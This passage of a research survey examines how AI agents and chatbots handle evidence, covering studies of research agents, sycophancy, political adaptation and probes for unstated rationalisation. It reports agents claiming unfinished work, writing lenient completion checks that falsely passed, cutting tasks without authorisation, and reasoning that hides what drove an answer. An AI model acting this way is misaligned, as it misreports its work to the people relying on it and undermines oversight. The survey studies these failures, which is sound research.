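| Some evidence not taken up | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The figures on revision need a different denominator. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it, and one that meets no contrary evidence can't revise in response to it. So the 26 percent doesn't mean that agents ignored refutations the other 74 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after contrary evidence in more traces than it left a contradiction unresolved. (The paper's appendix also contradicts itself. Its text puts this model's rate of revision at 4 percent and its table at 41, but only the table fits the overall figure.)

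Several features of the coding probably inflate the rate of unused evidence. The coder had instructions to treat every tool result as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file exists, and to leave out a link when in doubt. It read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. Three experts checked 25 of the coded traces and agreed with 95.7 percent of the coding. But they apparently judged only the steps and links the coder had marked, so that figure may not reflect missed links, which can make used evidence count as unused.

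An agent may also use a result without saying so in its trace, or say that it is using a result when it isn't. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 molecules with the right chemical formula, including the correct answer. It wrote that it was looking at the list, then tested a molecule with too few carbon atoms to be on it. The coder marked the list as unused, which seems fair, but a less careful reader could have believed what the agent wrote.

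Ríos-García and colleagues did not apply their coding to human work, so it is hard to say how bad these rates are. Chemists' notebooks also contain measurements that nobody mentions again.

In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the coding, they started agents partway through an earlier run by replaying its first steps. When they replayed nearly all of a failed run, the new agent succeeded at most 12 percent of the time in the tasks on spectra and ions, but at least 40 percent of the time in a routine machine-learning task. Agents evidently struggle to abandon a mistaken line of reasoning in the harder tasks, although in the ion task the failed run may also have used up much of the limited sample.

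### Changing the data to see whether the answer changes

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) raises a more basic objection to reading traces. Two agents could produce exactly the same trace even if only one of them would have changed its answer had the data been different, and a reader could not tell them apart. Zhang and Li therefore edited the data behind 18 biology questions, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or reversing it to favour another option, and reran the same agents.

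In one case, an agent had to identify the gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels, using data from which that gene, PECAM1, had been deleted. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

Agents running on three Claude models, including the recent Opus 5.5, answered 95 percent of the original questions correctly, and 83 percent when given no data. A stricter standard also required them to react when the evidence was removed and to follow it when it was reversed, and they met this standard in only 41 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but met the stricter standard in 31 percent of runs, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered 87 percent correctly and met it in 56 percent.

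Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable. A sensible scientist may suspect a dataset that contradicts well-established biology, and a multiple-choice question can reasonably be answered by eliminating the other options. But most runs that kept the answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could read the evidence, but what they already knew about the genes often outweighed it. This explains the result without assuming that the agents had a motive.

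### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may also fail to use a result because it can't work out what the result implies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) distinguished this inability from unwillingness by testing agents on invented organisms, each with 20 made-up genes and one hidden fault. Agents could raise, lower or block any gene and observe the effect, then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. The researchers knew how every organism worked, so they could calculate which experiments distinguished the true fault from other plausible ones.

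In organisms where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91 percent of sessions but named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. All three results favoured the true fault, yet after 14 more experiments the agent still blamed G008. A coder would probably mark this as ignored evidence.

The researchers then gave seven models the records of 43 real sessions, with decreasing amounts of help.

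| Help given with the record | Correct answers, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The models found the decisive result and drew the right conclusion when they were given the predictions, but they often failed without them, even though the question still asked them to compare the same two faults. Much of the problem was therefore the models' limited ability to work out what each hypothesis predicted, which a trace alone would not have revealed.

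The models were worse at recognising uninformative results. When two faults predicted practically the same outcome, the models correctly called the result uninformative only 30 to 53 percent of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the result, which resembles the overreaction to evidence in the biology benchmark EDB-Bio.

The agents' choice of experiments may still reflect a disposition. About 24 percent of their experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, hardly more than the 19 percent expected from choosing at random. Agents that both raised and lowered the faulty component's activity named it correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for agents that only raised or only lowered it. Testing in both directions may help, but agents that already suspected the right component may also have tested it more thoroughly.

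### What newer agents do

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open research problems. Each problem followed up an earlier paper and was proposed by a scientist who had worked on that paper. The agents had to do the research and write a paper on each problem. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check against the code and records behind them. In 68 papers, the agent claimed work it had not completed.

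The researchers also read the traces behind 64 of the papers. They found lenient self-checking in 58, failure to go back and fix a known problem in 34, and unauthorised cuts to the task in 21. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the launch program. It then wrote a completion check based on the program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent trusted it.

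Newer models did better on the check for honesty in the finished paper. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. However, GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and one failed item was enough to fail a paper.

Agents also fail by giving up on ideas too easily. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. In both runs the agent abandoned its most ambitious idea within ten hours, after testing it on small or artificial datasets. One of the authors called its conclusion "a huge leap".

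The coding scheme of Ríos-García and colleagues could count these episodes as revision after contrary evidence, which it treats as a good habit. Whether abandoning a hypothesis is a good habit depends on how strong the evidence against it was, which the scheme doesn't measure. The agent also had a subagent and outside AI tools review its drafts. The subagent never recommended acceptance, but one of the tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that verdict too much weight. It mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

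Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, but all 15 papers by the same Opus model failed the check in *Into the Unknown*. Both findings can be true, because a paper can contradict its own records through carelessness.

### Making agents write down their beliefs

One remedy for agents that rarely update their beliefs is to make them record those beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, had a GPT-5.5 agent enter each hypothesis in a register with a probability. The agent could change the probability only by attaching evidence. It could not declare a hypothesis supported until its probability reached 80 percent, or refuted until it fell to 20 percent.

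The agent investigated which crystal structures a simulation program favoured, and why. In one run, it assigned a probability of 50 percent to an explanation from standard chemistry and lowered this to 14 percent after testing. It then proposed a revised version of the explanation at 58 percent and lowered this to 18 percent after further tests. An ordinary planning agent using the same model spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs.

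The contrast partly results from the counting method. The researchers counted a belief update whenever the agent used the register to change a probability. The planning agent had no register and may have changed its mind without stating a number. Takahara and Mizoguchi also made only three runs per condition and did not test whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. The agent set its own probabilities and judged its own evidence.

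Every hypothesis that started above 70 percent ended up supported. These may simply have been good hypotheses, since many combined earlier ones that had already passed tests. But the agent may also have tested them too gently, and belief entrenchment would produce the same pattern. An agent may also fail to follow its protocol. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

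*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes a similar protocol in which the agent checks its hypotheses against all the experiments so far and then redistributes its belief among the hypotheses. This is closer to the step that Gogleva and colleagues found missing, because the agent has to consider how each result bears on each hypothesis.

### Looking for rationalisation inside the model

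Since a trace can leave out the real reason for an answer, some researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a separate program, called a probe, to predict the model's behaviour from these numbers.

*Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint favouring one option. The researchers focused on cases where the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Early in the reasoning, a probe could predict whether the model would follow the hint. At the end, a probe could detect whether an answer that matched the hint had depended on it.

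*Catching rationalization in the act* extended the work to three other small models. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes ranked a case in which it would switch to the hint above another case 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the reasoning, probes detected reliance on the hint better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the full text. In one model, a probe could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start and near the end of the reasoning, but hardly better than chance in the middle.

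This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit what determined the answer, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because "motivated" here means only that the hint changed the answer, which could also happen if the model simply trusted the hint. The method is also hard to apply to research agents. Training a probe requires many pairs of runs that differ only in a known hint, but an agent's work over several days contains no planted hint and has no matching run without one. Nobody outside the companies can see the activations of closed models either. The later study says that its results still need testing beyond multiple-choice questions.

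### Good results without good habits

In 2026, AI systems found new mathematical proofs and wrote some of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That seems hard to reconcile with these records, but a proof that passes the check is correct however the model found it. The finished proof would not show whether the model had ignored useful results or kept pursuing bad ideas for weeks.

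An external checker also makes unreliable work useful. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts. Fifty independent attempts would include at least one correct solution 99.5 percent of the time, and a checker could find it. Without a checker, a user who picked one of the 50 at random would be right only 10 percent of the time. The agents in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues would be much more useful with a checker, because their chance of succeeding four to six times in a row on the spectra and ion tasks was below 5 percent.

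However, a checker can confirm a result without confirming the explanation behind it. In the experiment with invented organisms, the researchers could verify a treatment by seeing whether the organism recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly identified the fault in only 55 percent of them. Often, changing a gene further down the chain had made up for a fault elsewhere. The agent that blamed G008 also cured its organism, so anyone who judged it by the cure alone would have accepted a false explanation, which could fail in the next organism.

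## What the measurements could tell people who take advice from AI

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or an investment has no automatic way to check the advice and often never learns whether it was right. An open-minded adviser is valuable to that person because its answers depend on the evidence. Its answer should change if the user brings a good study, but not if the user only insists, flatters or repeats an objection.

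### Openness and persuadability

Suppose two AI advisers each face 100 strong arguments against their answers and 100 weak ones.

| | Adviser A changed its answer | Adviser A kept it | Adviser B changed its answer | Adviser B kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak argument | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

Both advisers change their answer 100 times out of 200, so a single score for willingness to change would not distinguish them. But A is far more useful to a user who can't judge an argument. If A changes its answer after reading the argument, the probability that the argument is strong rises from 50 to 80 percent, whereas it stays at 50 percent if B changes its answer.

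Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models tend to change their answers either readily or rarely, whoever makes the opposing claim. They gave models factual questions with a claim that contradicted the model's answer, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as an expert or a textbook. The claim was correct in half the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would therefore score better than Sonnet 5 on a test of resistance to users but worse on a test of learning from good sources.

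Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, which would make it harder to persuade, regardless of who made the claim. But the same link appeared within single models, which also became less willing to follow trustworthy sources when the researchers added instructions not to defer to the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so the models were probably not trying to please the user in the moment, though training on human approval could still have created a habit of deferring.

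Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two kinds of change separately in four small open-weight models. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5 percent of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones after reading the note. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.1 and 53.7 percent. Qwen3 comes much closer to Adviser A. However, the two percentages for each model come from different questions, and the ones it first got wrong are probably harder.

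Even this test is incomplete, because the notes were always right. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) therefore adds a third requirement, that a model reject claims from sources the prompt describes as unreliable.

### Arguments on contested issues

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) introduced *MILLSTONE*, a benchmark they describe as a measure of open-mindedness. It takes 107 debates, along with arguments that people wrote for each side, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The topics range from gun control to whether golf is a sport. A model first chooses a side without reading any arguments, then answers again after reading arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

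If the model's most common answer flips, the researchers multiply the change in the share of "pro" answers by a weight. The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three-to-one splits and 3 for equal numbers of arguments on each side. They add up the results, divide by 9 and multiply by 100. For example, if a model's share of "pro" answers falls from 67 percent to 14 percent after it reads three arguments against and one in favour, the change of 0.53 adds 0.53 × 2 / 9 × 100, or about 12 points, to its score on that issue. The same change after equal numbers of arguments would add about 18 points.

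All the models tested are now old. Five took the full test, with Claude Opus 4 scoring highest (7.14) and Llama 3.1 405B lowest (5.19). Nine models answered questions on the ten issues on which the first five had differed most. Grok 3 moved most on these issues, scoring 10.58, or 39 percent above the median, and Grok 3 mini moved least, scoring 5.67.

A single argument sometimes had a large effect. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law in every answer. Adding one argument in favour reduced its opposition to 6.7 percent of answers. The change might be a sensible response to an excellent argument or an overreaction to a poor one.

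The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities, because Triedman and Shmatikov varied the number and balance of the arguments but not their quality. It gives the most weight to flips that follow equal numbers of arguments for each side, which are justified only if one side's arguments are better. Refusals may also have raised Opus 4's score. Before reading any arguments, the model declined to take a side on gun control 83 percent of the time, and the method records a refusal as a separate kind of answer, so starting to answer could count as a flip. Triedman and Shmatikov say the score fundamentally measures susceptibility to manipulation. On that reading, a high score should concern users whose chatbot searches the web, where anyone can publish arguments.

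### Users who doubt the science

A user's doubt alone is no reason for an adviser to change its answer to a settled scientific question. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether three small open-weight models retreat from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution when the user sounds sceptical. The questions stayed the same while the user's remarks ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. A model would be retreating if it hedged more or presented the consensus and its rejection as equally credible.

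None of the models retreated in this way in single answers about climate change. Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5-7B asserted it somewhat more but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed.

Cheon then trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72 percent of the time for Mistral, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed robust because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism, whereas Llama and Qwen detected it and still kept their answers. Mistral's accidental robustness could disappear if the user's doubt became obvious enough for the model to detect. Its answers did begin to change over five turns of increasing scepticism,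 though towards asserting the consensus more strongly.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. A probe can succeed by detecting the sceptical wording in the prompt, whether or not the model uses that information in its answer. When Cheon replaced part of Llama's internal activity to test for a causal effect, the result was not statistically significant.

The behavioural results show that testing a model on one topic with one question is not enough. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. Over five turns on climate, its statements of fact weakened while its rebuttals of myths grew stronger, so its average hardly changed. The experiment also covers only the weak-argument row of the table above, so a model that repeated the consensus regardless of what it was shown would pass.

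### Answers that follow the user's politics

Users also reveal their opinions in conversation without arguing for them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) examined how this affects the answers of six assistants in 7,500 conversations. A scripted user chatted about a topic, revealing a randomly chosen political view, then asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 10. On climate change, 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus.

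| Assistant | Refused to take a position on abortion | Climate score with strongly sceptical users | Climate score with strongly accepting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 6.78 | 8.35 |

The climate results are the most relevant to open-mindedness, because a user's politics are not evidence about the atmosphere. Four assistants gave practically the same answer to everyone. Gemma refused to take a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok sided outright with sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them. But Grok also scored lower with users who accepted the science than with users who had revealed no view (9.64), so agreeing with the user can't fully explain its scores.

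GPT-5.5's average answer on abortion ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones, on a scale where 10 meant legal in all cases. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97 percent of the time with everyone else. Adapting to the user is easier to defend here, since a good adviser may take the user's values into account. It is harder to defend when the assistant presents the answer as its own view, because the user can't know that someone else received a different one. All six assistants also adapted to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

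An average score would hide most of the change in a model's answers from one user to another. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion, and when refusals counted as a neutral 5, their averages were 5.10 and 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still shifted its answers towards conservative users' views, but no longer towards liberal users' views. The study accessed the commercial models through APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

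### Whether users can tell good advice from bad

People would need published measurements less if they could recognise a poor adviser themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave American undergraduates difficult questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for a set answer. In one experiment, the adviser was right in the first four conversations for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer. Students who never learned the correct answers gave in to the reliable adviser 90 percent of the time and to the unreliable one 89 percent.

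The students had been unsure of their answers to that fifth question. In another experiment, students had answered the fifth question correctly, with about 95 percent confidence, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it persuaded 38 percent of students after four correct conversations and 48 percent after four wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback after every conversation, the figures were 67 and 21 percent. Feedback therefore made students more distrustful of a bad adviser, but also easier to mislead when a previously good one was wrong.

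Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy demanding thinking were best at resisting persuasion. The adviser had instructions to persuade, and the experiments varied whether it was right, not how well it reasoned, so they don't directly test whether people can distinguish careful reasoning from confident talk. But if students can't recognise an adviser that is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice a subtler fault such as ignoring contrary evidence.

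Showing users more information may not help them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), breaking the AI's advice into parts and adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. Participants improved because they followed the advice more often, not because they got better at judging it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreeable advice can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose a user thinks a theory has a 50 percent chance of being true and asks a chatbot for evidence. The chatbot offers three examples that fit the theory, and the user treats each as doubling the odds. The odds rise from even to 8 to 1, which puts the user's confidence at about 89 percent. But if the chatbot chose the examples because they fit the theory, it would have found three whether or not the theory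 was true, so the user's confidence should have stayed at 50 percent.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Some developers publish measurements of how their own models handle politics. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses, and that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, the test has 1,350 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

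OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts with different political slants. The company says it left out behaviour tied to web search, but the arguments a chatbot finds in a search could sway it, as in MillStone. Timoneda notes that both companies' tests consist of single exchanges, so neither can detect whether answers change as a user reveals more.

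These tests measure symmetry, which is different from sensitivity to evidence. An adviser that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the safety of vaccines would be even-handed but would badly misrepresent the evidence. Symmetry is also difficult to score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic used GPT-5 to check its grading, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

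Nobody appears to have tested whether scores for even-handedness, or any other reasoning disposition, predict the quality of a model's advice. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a weak indication. It scored models on whether they used similar rhetoric for matched left-wing and right-wing topics, giving Grok 4.3 25 percent and GPT-5.5 38 percent. Grok also did worse in Timoneda's conversations about climate change, but on abortion the two models' answers followed the user's politics about equally. Two models are far too few to establish a relationship.

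### Scores as labels and targets

Publishing a score can change how people respond to advice without changing the advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most economists hold. Warning people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive, although its instructions were the same. The warning therefore led people to reject good advice. Nobody seems to have tested the label "open-minded", but it could plausibly lead people to accept bad advice.

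A questionnaire score would be a particularly poor basis for such a label, because it reflects only which statements a model endorses. The score may also be unstable, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models' positions on a political questionnaire changed with the language of the questions.

Once a score matters commercially, developers have a reason to train for it. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 news report that the US government would require AI vendors to measure political bias if they sell to the federal government. Developers could easily train a model to agree that people should consider contrary evidence, but this might not change how the model itself handles evidence. Researchers already use a developer's test to guide training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts from the categories in Anthropic's test,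 trained models on them and measured the result with Anthropic's method. Such training may make models fairer, but a higher score afterwards is weaker evidence that they are fair on other kinds of request.

Training on behaviour can also go wrong if it targets only part of what an adviser should do. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when users objected. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave in fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes after reading a reference note also fell, by 54 points. A company could truthfully advertise the first result while selling an adviser that is less likely to correct its mistakes. Training for both goals at once worked better, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

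Phan and colleagues describe a similar problem with political balance. The model learned to hedge and refuse when they rewarded only balanced rhetoric, and adopted whatever slant the request had when they rewarded only helpfulness. Rewarding both raised a small Qwen model's scores from 21 to 62 percent for balance and from 52 to 95 percent for helpfulness.

### Evidence for calling a model open-minded

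A public claim that a model is open-minded should rest on separate figures for how the model responds to strong and weak arguments. People should rate the arguments' strength before any model sees them, and some of the strong arguments should oppose correct answers. As Shapira and colleagues point out, whether a change is justified depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right.

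The test also needs enough different arguments. With 100 strong and 100 weak ones, Adviser A's rates of 80 and 20 percent differ by 60 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A test of that size could not reliably rank two advisers whose differences were 60 and 50 points.

The results should hold across several subjects, in long conversations and with users of different views. Developers would also have to repeat the test with each release. Timoneda proposes that each model's documentation include how often the model answers different kinds of users and how much its position depends on theirs, on a contested topic, a settled one and a trivial one.

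These measurements would not show that open-minded models give better advice. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning people to advisers that differ in how well they distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, then comparing the decisions people make. The advisers would need similar factual knowledge, because a better-informed adviser might lead people to better decisions regardless of its disposition. Until someone runs such a trial, a developer could still publish a narrower claim, such as that its model changed its answer after 80 percent of strong objections and 20 percent of weak ones on a named set of medical questions.
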